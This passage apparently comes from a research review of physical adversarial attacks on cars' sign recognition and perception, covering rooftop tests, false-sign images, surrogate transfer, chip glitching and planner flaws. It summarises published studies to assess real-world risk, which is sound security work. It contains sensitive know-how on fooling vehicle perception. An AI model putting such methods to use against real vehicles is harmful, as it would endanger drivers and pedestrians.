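- the attack that Eykholt and colleagues aimed at YOLO in 2018
- an attack that Zhao and colleagues published in 2019
- the 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues

None of the original researchers had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt all three attacks from the papers and consulted those researchers. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt attacks hid signs 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Two of the rebuilt attacks were about as strong as the originals, and the second was stronger.

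The team computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. That made 12 altered signs, six of each type. Five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park with no other vehicles or people present, on sunny afternoons between one and four o'clock. Each car started about 50 metres away, beyond the distance at which it normally detected the sign, and approached at 5 mph, the fastest the car park allowed. The researchers judged the attacks by what the driver would see on the display. A hiding attack succeeded if the stop sign did not appear before the car passed it, or if the speed limit did not appear as the car passed. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

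The table shows the number of runs, out of three, in which each altered sign did not appear on the display. The last column gives the transfer rate between research models reported in the paper that introduced the attack.

| Attack | Surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed | Car 3, speed | Car 4, speed | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9% |
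| 2018 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9% |
| 2019 | YOLO v5 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.1% |
| 2019 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.1% |
| 2022 | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |
| 2022 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, both in every run. Both hid the stop sign from car 2, which still read the altered speed-limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the three original papers.

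The published success rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, even with the speed-limit signs that it had reportedly hidden from a production car in 2022. The attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs when the team computed it on Faster R-CNN, but the YOLO v5 version failed. Wang and colleagues suggested that car 2's stop-sign function might be weaker than research models because its maker had tuned it to avoid false alarms or had not yet adopted newer designs. They could not check either explanation without seeing the software.

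Wang's team used a stricter and more relevant measure than the original papers, which explains part of the gap between 6.67% and 51.6%. The original papers reported model-level success over single video frames, while Wang's team measured system-level success over whole approaches. The team thinks spatial memorization, the cars' memory for signs, may also be a major factor.

Several features of the test limit how far the result carries:

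- Speed. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and at 35 mph about three. A hiding attack has to last the whole time, so the slow approach probably favoured the cars.
- Light. Every run took place in bright sun, between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, so the test says nothing about dusk, rain or night.
- Repeats. An attack that works a third of the time would still fail three runs in a row about 30% of the time. The team replied that each approach already gave the car many chances to detect the sign, and that 30 repeats would take at least ten hours, over which the light would change completely.
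- Choice of cars. The team estimated that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure adds up all sales of five brands, although the team tested four cars, one from each of four brands. If the Toyota was the car left out, the other four brands account for only about 19%, and even that assumes that every model of a brand reads signs in the same way.
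- Type of attack. The team tested only hiding attacks. It tried no posters designed to make a car report a sign that was not there, and none designed to change one sign into another.

The team computed one pattern for each combination of attack, surrogate and sign, whereas Morgulis and colleagues selected the best ones from 1,500 candidates. This may help to explain why every altered speed-limit sign failed on the roof when 40% of the selected ones had worked in the desert, although the cars and the kinds of attack also differed. The 2025 result measures how published attacks perform when someone simply prints them. An attacker who can test many patterns on the target car might do better.

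The cars could not have read the signs from a stored map, because the team had put them up temporarily on a roof, where no map would show them. The team informed all four manufacturers but published no replies. It agreed to keep the models anonymous, so owners of car 2 cannot learn from the study that their car is the vulnerable one.

### Signs that are not there

The newest product test was of appearing attacks, and its result was almost the opposite. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used text-to-image models, which turn a written description into a picture. Two of the researchers also worked on the rooftop study. Their method adjusts the picture until a surrogate detector, YOLO v5, detects the chosen sign, while keeping out readable clues such as the word "STOP". The picture is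 meant to pass for graffiti or a logo, and some versions include pandas. Each picture takes 27 minutes to compute.

The researchers drove two production cars from unnamed leading brands past the printed images on a sunny afternoon, with the image either straight ahead or off to the side. They made ten passes for each set-up while a person in the back seat watched the display. Between passes, they moved the car away to clear its memory of the sign. In 97% of the passes, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that did not exist.

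A high rate is less surprising here than it would be for a hiding attack, because one detection is enough to fool a car that remembers signs. Ten passes per set-up make this firmer evidence than a single drive past a sign, but the test covered only two cars and two types of sign. Ma and colleagues did not report testing an ordinary poster of similar shape and colour, so it is uncertain how much of the effect came from the computation. In their digital tests on research detectors, success fell below 1% without the part of the computation that targets the detector.

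The images also had to look harmless to people, and the result was mixed. Only 21% of 121 volunteers took the computed images for a real sign of the intended type, compared with 90% for genuine signs. But only 41% thought the images likely to appear in daily life, so such a poster would look odd to many people.

Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision, but on the two production cars they observed only the display. Their evidence of unwanted stops comes from a driving simulator, where a false stop sign halted the car in all ten runs. In the other teams' product tests, computed patterns changed what a car reported or started its wipers, but none changed its speed or direction. The two cases in which a production car moved dangerously, Tencent's fake lane and McAfee's speed limit, both involved plain materials rather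 than computed patterns.

More recent experiments attack software that steers directly from camera images. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers put a phone on the back of one vehicle and displayed computed images on it to steer the vehicle behind towards a place the attacker chose. They tested this indoors with a research vehicle, so it does not show that the attack works on cars people can buy.

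There is little evidence on current products. For recent Tesla software, it consists of the single run from 2024 and perhaps the rooftop tests, whose four cars may have included a Model 3. Every team that tested products used cars that need a human driver. Their results do not transfer easily to robotaxis, because robotaxis have extra sensors and detailed maps.

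## How much must the attacker know about the target?

A strip of tape or a projected sign can mislead a car even if the attacker knows nothing about its software. A computed pattern is harder to make, because the attacker needs a model to compute it on. Attackers who have the target model's parameters can usually make the pattern work, but patterns meant to hide objects have mostly failed against real cars when computed on a substitute model.

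Someone who wants to attack a car has four options. They can extract the neural network from the car's computer, choose a car that runs published software, buy or rent a car of the same model and test patterns on it, or develop the attack on a surrogate network without access to the target.

### Taking the network out of the car

Tencent Keen Security Lab broke into its Tesla's Autopilot computer and found that the firmware was not encrypted, but the lab still did not have white-box access to the network. Tesla had converted the network's calculations from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers to make them faster, and some layers were proprietary and existed only as compiled code. The lab could not calculate gradients through those layers, so it treated the whole network as a black box.

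The search was slow because each trial picture had to go to the car, and the score took at least a second to come back. The lab found that standard black-box methods, which either estimate gradients or train a copy of the network, needed too many trials. The search that finally started the wipers used 50 patterns per round, so each round took at least 50 seconds.

Three students from the Technical University of Berlin later broke into the same family of computers through the hardware. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the programme note for their conference talk, describes voltage glitching, which disturbs a chip's power supply to get past its protections. It let them extract any code and user data, including a secret key that identifies the Autopilot computer to Tesla's servers. According to Notebookcheck, they lowered the voltage by 560 millivolts, and the attack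 took about 600 euros' worth of tools, time and specialist knowledge.

Extraction therefore requires only inexpensive equipment but a lot of skill. Tesla said the Tencent work took "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill", as InsideEVs reported in *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. The Berlin students presented their method as a way to recover data for crash investigations, not to attack the cameras. Neither team computed an adversarial pattern from extracted parameters. An attacker who wanted to do this would still have to rebuild the network in a form that allows gradients to be computed.

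### Cars that run published software

An attacker doesn't need to break into a car to get its driving software if that software is public. Openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance program that owners install in their own cars, and anyone can download its neural network. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) used this network to design road patches that look like dirt and mislead automatic lane centring. The attack caused a collision in every scenario in their safety tests, even with automatic emergency braking. They ran the tests in a simulator and in a real car, where they fed the attack's effects into the system rather than laying a patch on a public road.

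This level of access is easy to get and allows strong attacks. But far fewer people drive with openpilot than with manufacturers' own systems, so the result applies to only a small share of cars in use.

### Testing on a car of one's own

Most cars run closed software, but anyone can buy or rent one and test it on altered signs. However, the car's display shows no confidence score, so the attacker cannot tell which changes improve a pattern.

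Black-box methods that need feedback typically take hundreds of trials. If one pass by a sign took five minutes, including the drive back to the start, 500 trials would take about 42 hours, and the daylight would change throughout. The Harman group avoided most of this driving by first screening its candidates on a television.

When researchers used a car's own reactions to guide the search, they arrived at simple attacks. McAfee removed stickers from a sign until only a strip of tape was left, and Tencent, which searched using images on a television, ended up with a texture like stone or water. Feedback from the real product may therefore be more useful for finding crude tricks than for refining elaborate patterns, though two cases are too few to be sure.

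### Working from a surrogate

An attacker with no access to the target model computes the pattern on a public model and relies on it transferring to the target. *The Outline of Deception* describes black-box attacks as closer to real conditions than white-box ones. Success rates fall sharply when a pattern is used on a different model. In the 2018 outdoor sticker tests, the patterns worked less than a third as often on a second detector as on the one they were designed for, and only two of the 30 rooftop combinations fooled a car.

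These experiments probably still overstate the attacker's chances, because research models often share public training pictures. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tests attacks without that advantage. The attacker does not know the target's training pictures or its list of labels, gets no response from it and has only one attempt. The researchers trained pairs of networks with the same design on standard collections of small pictures, varying how many labels and training pictures the two networks shared. They then computed alterations on one network and measured how much accuracy the other lost.

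Raff and colleagues summarize the result as a success rate of 33% or lower with imperfect knowledge, compared with 100% for a white-box attack. Raff worked on both papers. The comparison is useful but rough. One combination reached 35%, when the two networks shared half the labels and three-quarters of the pictures. The experiment also measured lost accuracy, and a network that gets 70% of clean pictures right can lose at most 70 points, so its scores cannot be compared directly with a 100% success rate.

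More surprisingly, the attacks became hard to predict. On the two more varied image collections, success correlated strongly with the share of training pictures the networks had in common (0.81 and 0.82). On a simpler collection the correlation was −0.43, so sharing more pictures went with slightly worse attacks. Results also varied more from run to run when the networks shared few labels, so an attacker with only one attempt would have to plan for a poor result.

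Richards and colleagues also partly solved this problem for the attacker. At each step of the calculation, their method hides a random selection of labels and computes the change to the picture, then averages the results of 100 such runs. The pattern then cannot depend on one easy confusion, such as that between two breeds of dog, which the target might not have learned to distinguish. The attack's success rate became much steadier, and the attacker could estimate a minimum rate in advance. The usual defence, retraining on attacked pictures, did badly in these conditions, and when attacker and defender shared few labels, it lowered the defender's accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 points.

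All of this work used digital pictures, with no camera or road signs. Someone attacking a car has the advantage that the list of labels is easy to guess, because countries standardise their signs, but the manufacturer's training pictures remain secret.

Researchers disagree about whether it also helps to keep a network's design secret. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu and colleagues found that attackers who did not know the design overestimated their success but did about as well as those with full knowledge. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), Alecci, Conti and colleagues reached a different conclusion after about 13,000 tests. They collected separate sets of pictures from Google and Bing for three simple tasks, such as telling bicycles from motorbikes, and tested every combination in which the attacker and target matched or differed in picture source, network design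 and the balance between the two labels.

Each kind of mismatch weakened the attacks, and many attacks transferred poorly between designs. Alecci and colleagues point out that real attackers do not know in advance which mismatches they face. Simple alterations that obscure a picture were also effective, and they require no surrogate. The two studies used different attacks and tasks, so neither establishes how much a secret design protects a car.

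Appearing attacks seem to need less knowledge of the target. Ma and colleagues computed false signs on a public detector, and the signs fooled two production cars in nearly every pass. Even a weak surrogate may be good enough, since one detection can be enough for the attack to succeed.

### What outsiders can reach in practice

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared researchers' assumptions about attackers with practice. They listed what each of the six most studied kinds of attack on AI systems requires, such as the model's parameters, its training data, or the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. In 2023 they asked 271 people who work with AI what an outsider could access in one of their projects.

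For evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples, only 4.1% of practitioners reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. The figure rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. The table compares the number of queries, or inputs, that practitioners said an outsider can submit with the minimum that 11 published black-box attacks need.

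| Queries | Published attacks that need this many | Practitioners who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 15.6% |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, because most attacks need a number of queries that few organisations allow. The mismatch is smaller than it looks in the table, since an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows unlimited ones, and about 24% of practitioners allowed more than 1,000. In another 7.4% of projects, outsiders could submit inputs but could not access the model, its training data or its outputs, which is also the position of someone who puts a sticker on a sign and walks away.

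The survey is a weak guide to cars. Only 9.2% of participants, about 25 people, worked for car companies or their suppliers, and the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and personal contacts. The questions also covered the access that organisations give, not what a determined person could take from a product, and Grosse and colleagues note that the real exposure may be larger. A carmaker cannot limit queries as an online service can, because anyone who owns the car can show it as many signs as time allows.

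### A traffic-sign attack as a risk assessment

An attacker who knows everything about the model must still make the pattern and get it to work outdoors. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied this problem from a security analyst's perspective in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*. Risk analysts multiply an event's likelihood by its impact, and an attack that few people can carry out has a low likelihood. Hamon and Junklewitz therefore investigated whether someone could reproduce a published attack from its paper and code, and whether a malicious person could apply it in real conditions.

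Researchers aimed the white-box version of GRAPHITE, an unusually well-documented attack, at a small classifier of German road signs. GRAPHITE starts with a pattern that can cover the whole picture and repeatedly trims the least useful parts until the attack stops working. It then keeps the last version that worked.

Reproducing the attack took two researchers a lot of effort. The paper left out several settings, which they found only in the published code, and they had to fix faults in that code. Their version succeeded in 75.4% of simulated views, close to the original's 77.5%. But the rate fell to 55.0% when they used a different set of simulated views, which suggests that the designers had tuned the attack to their own test conditions.

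To judge whether the attack would work outside the computer, Hamon and Junklewitz simulated errors in printing and placing the patch, as well as changes in the view. The success rate fell from 70% without these disturbances to 35% in a brighter picture, 23% when the perspective changed, and between 7% and 18% with all the disturbances together. They also printed patches on office paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The result held up fairly well under different lighting, but a slight adjustment of the camera changed it. They did no tests outdoors.

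Hamon and Junklewitz had expertise in both AI and security, but with limited time they could not reliably produce working patches, even indoors. They concluded that an attack on a real road would take significant resources and knowledge, which lowers the threat rating for now. Their experience suggests that the attack is difficult but still possible, since Chen and colleagues had already driven past working adversarial signs in a car park five years earlier. Some of the work has probably become easier since 2023, because AI coding tools can now do much of the repairing and rewriting of research code, though someone still has to print the patch and place it accurately.

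### How well secrecy protects a car

One argument against relying on secrecy is that manufacturers sell the same car in very large numbers, so an attacker needs to study only one. Tencent's lab stressed that its wiper and lane attacks did not require breaking into the target car, so an attacker can develop such attacks on one car in a workshop and use them against all the others.

Researchers reverse-engineered a machine-learning antivirus product from Cylance, which was possible because the company sold it to home users. They found the features it treated as signs of a harmless file and added them to malicious files. Raff and colleagues, who describe this case, generally doubt that adversarial attacks justify expensive defences, but they consider hardened models worthwhile when a motivated adversary can reverse-engineer the product. That condition also applies to cars sold to the public.

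Attackers can also guess part of the design, because many vision systems start from the same few backbones, which are general-purpose image networks that developers adapt to their own task. Richards and colleagues thought this reuse common enough to give their attacker a model with the same design as the target.

A successful pattern is also easy to copy. Once one person has found it, everyone else needs only a printer. The rooftop success rate of two in 30 would be hopeless for someone with a single attempt, but good enough for someone who can test 30 combinations on a rented car and publish the two that work.

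An attacker's knowledge of the target can go out of date because the target keeps changing. Tencent's lab took control of Autopilot through a flaw in software version 2018.6.1, and Tesla fixed the flaw in version 2018.24. The vision software's main data structure also shrank from nearly 900 megabytes to a little over 400 between two versions that the lab examined. Raff and colleagues suggest regular retraining as a defence, because an attack becomes less useful when the model changes.

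Cars also differ in which patterns fool them. Neither pattern that hid the stop sign from car 2 worked on car 1. Cars of many makes drive past a sticker on a public road, so a pattern tuned to one make would affect only part of the traffic. The attacker cannot easily learn which cars will pass or which software version each is running.

Updates protect less than this suggests if they arrive late or leave the weakness in place. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye announced a fix for the older cars that misread the taped sign. A new version of a network probably learns from many of the same pictures as the old one. In Richards and colleagues' experiment, shared pictures made transfer easier on the more varied datasets, so a pattern might still work after an update. None of the teams that fooled a production car with a computed pattern reported testing it again after an update.

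Openly released driving models could further weaken the protection that secrecy offers, because attackers can use them as surrogates that drive a car instead of only labeling signs. The evidence from 2026 is limited. *Beyond Crash* assumes that some attackers can obtain a car's weights from its make and model, and it reports that its patches worked on two open driving models, SimLingo and TCP. But the researchers did not test the patches on a production car, so the result does not show that an attack computed on an open model would transfer to one.

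Attackers would gain most from open models if a carmaker built its product on one. The surrogate and the target would then have the same design and much of the same training data, so an attacker could calculate gradients on something close to the real network. An open model would give attackers only a better starting point for transfer against carmakers that train their own networks on their own recordings.

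## Does the rest of the vehicle catch the error?

The rest of the vehicle often corrects for a missed stop sign, because a car that misses the sign in some camera frames will usually detect it in others. It is much worse at preventing stops for signs that aren't there, because most safeguards are designed to prevent collisions and lane departures.

Several layers lie between a misread image and a dangerous movement, and each can correct the error or pass it on. Manufacturers publish little about how these layers work. The table's driver-assistance column draws mainly on Tesla's manual and the rooftop tests of four cars, and its robotaxi column draws mainly on Waymo's descriptions of its own vehicles.

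| Layer | Typical driver-assistance car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking across frames | Probably, but makers give no details | Probably, but makers give no details |
| Long memory for signs | In three of the four cars on the roof | Unknown |
| Map that already holds the signs | In some cars, with gaps | Yes, made before service begins |
| Lidar and radar | In some cars | Yes |
| Planner that acts on the sign | In some cars; others only show an icon | Yes |
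| Remote staff | No | Yes, but they do not watch continuously |
| Human driver | Yes | No |

If the sign reader only displays an icon, a misread sign can affect the car's motion only if the driver acts on it. The vehicle's other layers matter more in cars that brake or steer by themselves, but these cars are harder to study. Researchers have mostly used simulators and open-source driving software. Of the experiments described here, only the tests of memory for signs used complete cars that people can buy.

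### Tracking across frames

A tracker normally needs several detections in a row before it starts tracking an object, and several misses in a row before it drops one. The open-source driving system Autoware.AI drops an object after five missed frames, while one research tracker waits for 40, which is two seconds at 20 frames per second. If a sticker hid a sign in 90% of frames at random, the chance that the sign would be hidden for any given five frames in a row would be 59%, but for 40 frames it would be only 1.5%.

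In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs could get past such a tracker. They printed full-size altered signs, set them up beside a real road and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to four. They ran the film through four detectors and recorded how often each one found the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and randomly deleted its detections to match the rates measured on film. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's open-source Apollo driving system, and openpilot's speed control.

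The simulated car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each setting, although the strongest attack had a model-level success rate of 71%. That figure overstates the stickers' effect, because the model, YOLO v2, missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time when averaged over the same distances. The stickers therefore added only about five percentage points. YOLO v2 never detected even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, and between 10 and 20 metres it detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

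The other attacks failed mostly because they were weak while the car was still far enough away to stop. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. In one attack on YOLO v3, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker was already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

Wang's team then redesigned the attacks in two ways. They computed the pattern only for distances that affect the outcome, from the point where the detector first sees a clean sign down to the minimum braking distance. They also corrected the mix of sign sizes in the calculation. A sign of real width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ wide in the picture, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. At a constant speed, the share of frames in which the sign has size $s$ is therefore

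$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

A sign looks small for most of the car's approach, but earlier attacks were designed as if all sizes were equally common. The table shows how often the simulated car ran the stop sign, excluding speeds at which it sometimes ran even an unaltered sign.

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
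| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

A tracker stops attacks designed without it in mind, but not necessarily attacks designed to get past it. A commercial system would probably resist the redesigned attacks better, because the attackers had white-box access to the detector and the simulated car had no long-term memory for signs.

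The attack's success also depends on how hard the car brakes. From 35 mph, a car needs about 36 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s², and about 20 metres if it brakes hard, at 6 m/s². With gentle braking, even the original attack on YOLO v5 made the car fail to stop at the sign in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings, but with hard braking the car always stopped.

Trackers protected pedestrians less well. When a pedestrian wore a T-shirt with a published pattern that hides its wearer from detectors, the simulated car hit them in about 47% of runs. After the pattern was redesigned, the car hit them in 82%.

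An appearing attack also has to last long enough for a tracker to accept the false object. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) computed a picture of a red camellia that a detector classifies as a stop sign, and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. At full size on a sign post, the flower stopped the car. On one pedestrian's shirt it was too small, and the car drove on in all ten runs. They then split the flower across two pedestrians' shirts so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. The car ignored it when the pedestrians stood still, but stopped in up to half the runs when they walked at about the car's speed and stayed in view. Some real cars react to much briefer errors than the simulated car did.

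### Memory for signs

Wang and colleagues discovered spatial memorization during their rooftop tests. They showed each of the four parked cars a roadside sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every run, even after a one-second display and a 60-second wait. Car 1 no longer did so after 20 seconds.

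This design makes sense for a driver, who needs to know the speed limit after the sign has gone out of view. It also changes the odds for an attacker. Suppose the car has $m$ separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and the attack fools it at each moment with probability $p$. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, and an appearing attack only once:

$$P_{\text{hiding}} = p^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appearing}} = 1 - (1 - p)^m$$

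If an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten moments, a hiding attack succeeds about 35% of the time, while an appearing attack almost always succeeds. Even an appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment would succeed in 65% of approaches.

These figures assume that the moments are independent, but neighbouring frames share the same light and nearly the same angle, so a sign hidden in one is probably hidden in the next. If the moments were perfectly correlated, both attacks would succeed 90% of the time. Real approaches fall between these two cases, so the formula probably understates the success rate of hiding attacks and overstates that of appearing attacks.

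The number of moments, $m$, depends on speed. In the team's version of the formula, $m = d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a sign. If $t$ is one second, a car covering 50 metres has about 22 chances to store the sign at 5 mph, the speed of the rooftop tests, but only about three at 35 mph. A hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment would succeed 9% of the time at 5 mph and 71% of the time at 35 mph.

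Wang's team reassessed the three hiding attacks with the full formula, which lets the success rate vary with distance. They printed the patterns, tested them outdoors against the detectors they were designed for, and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of storage times.

| Hiding attack | Share of frames in which it hid the stop sign | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
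|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Against six other detectors, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. The 2019 attack also had an appearing version, for which the formula gives higher success rates. Its estimated success was 87.6% against the detector it targeted and 64.2% against the others, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding version. These figures were calculated rather than observed on cars, but they are consistent with the near-perfect results that Ma and colleagues later got with false signs on two production cars.

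The rooftop results only partly support the team's suggestion that memory was a major reason most of the attacks failed. Car 1, which forgot signs, resisted every attack, and the only car that missed a sign was car 2, which remembered them. Memory cannot help a car that never detects the sign. Four cars are too few to separate the effects of memory and detector quality, but detector quality probably mattered at least as much.

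### Maps, lidar and radar

A map can supply a sign that the cameras missed. It offers less protection against a false sign, because some real signs, such as temporary ones at roadworks, are not on the map, so a car cannot safely ignore every unmapped sign. A map also does not show pedestrians, other vehicles or objects on the road.

Lidar and radar can help catch camera errors. Lidar measures shape and distance, so a sticker or printed shirt barely affects it, and a car that combines lidar with cameras can detect a person whom the cameras have missed. But lidar is poor at reading surface markings, so it can detect a sign beside the road but generally can't distinguish a stop sign from a 45 speed limit sign. Combining sensors therefore protects much better against obstacles hidden from the cameras than against altered signs.

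Vehicles commonly combine camera and lidar data in one of two ways. In early fusion, the software merges the data before it looks for objects. In late fusion, separate programs find objects in the camera data and in the lidar data, and another step matches the results, for example by checking whether their bounding boxes overlap. Either way, developers rely on at least one sensor being right.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked that assumption with a single object. They started from a digital model of an ordinary traffic cone and shifted points on its surface, calculating how each shift would change both the camera picture and the lidar data. The finished cone looks slightly worn or broken. The researchers had white-box access to the perception software of Apollo and Autoware.AI, and their results came from several settings:

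- On recorded drives, with 100 scenes for each of three types of object, the altered objects escaped detection more than 91% of the time.
- In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.
- On a real vehicle, the lidar missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames.
- In a miniature set-up with a real camera and lidar, both sensors missed the object at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions.

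The attack therefore works on combined sensors in principle, and it transferred to other fusion software about 75% of the time. But nobody drove a complete full-size car towards the object with all its systems running, and the attack did not target radar, which Waymo's cars also carry.

In a 2026 survey also titled *SoK*, only seven of 48 studies attacked a combination of sensors. One of them used specially made objects against camera, lidar and radar together. Sixteen of the 48 studies recommend sensor fusion as a defence, and the survey criticises such recommendations because researchers often have not tested whether fusion stops the attack in question.

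A second sensor also helps only if the software gives it enough weight. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in simulation, disturbing their cameras but leaving their lidar intact. They used blur, electromagnetic interference and digitally inserted ghost objects, not printed patterns. The programs' driving scores, which combine the distance covered with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell by up to 99%. Disturbing only some of the frames also caused serious failures. The test shows that working lidar does not guarantee safety, but it covered only one 1.1-kilometre route, so it does not establish how often lidar fails to help.

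### Rules that check the steering

Some driving programs check a neural network's output against simple rules before acting on it. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested how much this helps. They ran three complete driving programs from a public competition, unmodified, in the CARLA simulator. The programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, all use cameras without lidar. The researchers computed patches with white-box access to each network and placed them in the simulated town to try to make the car stop or steer out of its lane.

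The stopping patches worked on all three programs. One of them, TCP, drove normally over a patch of random noise and over a computed patch that did not account for the simulator's lighting, but the full version of the patch stopped the car in each of three trials. The researchers had switched off the simulator's light and shadow on the patches to make them easier to compute, which probably helped the attack.

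The steering patches failed against TCP and NEAT, even though they fooled both networks. Each network outputs a list of points for the car to follow, and a controller turns the points into steering commands. On a straight road, the patch made TCP's network aim left, towards the opposite lane, but the car kept going straight. Both programs steer towards the next GPS target on the route if the network's path points too far away from it.

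When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patch did push the car out of its lane. The attack on NEAT still failed, probably because of NEAT's controller. The researchers estimate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The rule doesn't prevent stopping attacks, because it checks the car's direction, which stopping doesn't change.

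This is good evidence that a simple check without machine learning can defeat an attack that has completely fooled the network. But it comes from three research programs at two locations in a simulated town. The attackers also did not design their patches to account for the rules, whereas Wang's team had accounted for the tracker.

### Driving models with fewer checks

Some newer designs use an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that goes directly from sensor data to a path or to steering and braking commands, with no separate detector, tracker or planner in between. Developers can still add checks around the network, as in TCP, but some research models have none.

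Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners of this kind. Each planner scores a fixed set of possible paths (16,384 in one case) and picks the one with the highest score. Two of the planners include scores for collision risk and for staying on the road, but these also come from the neural network's reading of the camera images, so an attack on the images can corrupt them as well as the other scores. No later step checks the chosen path against the physical surroundings.

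In a digital attack with white-box access, the researchers changed each colour value in the front camera's image by at most 8 out of 255, and the planners' collision rates reached 26% to 51%. Simulated printed patches on the backs of other vehicles in recorded drives had weaker and less consistent effects. The study therefore supports adding an independent safety check, but it provides little evidence about how a real poster would affect a vehicle.

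Experiments on small physical vehicles show what can happen when almost all of the layers are absent. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested a small robot car with one camera in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. A neural network picked a point on the track to aim for, and a simple controller steered towards it at one to two metres per second. In each of ten trials, the car drove normally for five seconds, then a projector cast false lane lines on the ground for eight. The car's average steering deviation rose from 0.02 to 0.27 on its own scale.

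The projection worked through the camera, as a real roadside attack would, but it needed no computed pattern. The other attacks in the study altered data inside the car's software, which requires hacking into it. The researchers did not measure whether the car left its lane, and they warn that the results may not apply to vehicles with several sensors.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

A planner that brakes whenever it is unsure protects against many collisions, but an attacker can exploit that caution. For *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues wrote a program that generated driving scenes, added ordinary objects such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles, and looked for cases where the car stopped although the objects should not have affected it. They found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it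 from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

For example, a flaw in Apollo's planner can make the car stop in front of an empty lane. The planner starts with the full width of the lane and, for each stationary object, moves the nearer boundary to the object's edge plus a safety margin of 0.4 metres. It treats the lane as blocked if the remaining width is less than the car's width of 2.11 metres. Boxes just outside both edges of a 2.8-metre lane would therefore leave a calculated width of only two metres, and the car would stop.

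The car in this example detects the boxes correctly, and the error lies in the planner's rule, so the boxes are not a physical adversarial example. Wan and colleagues needed the source code to find the flaws, but anyone who knew about one could exploit it with a few boxes. They confirmed the effects in simulation and with sensor recordings from a real vehicle, but did not test a robotaxi in service.

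### The people who can step in

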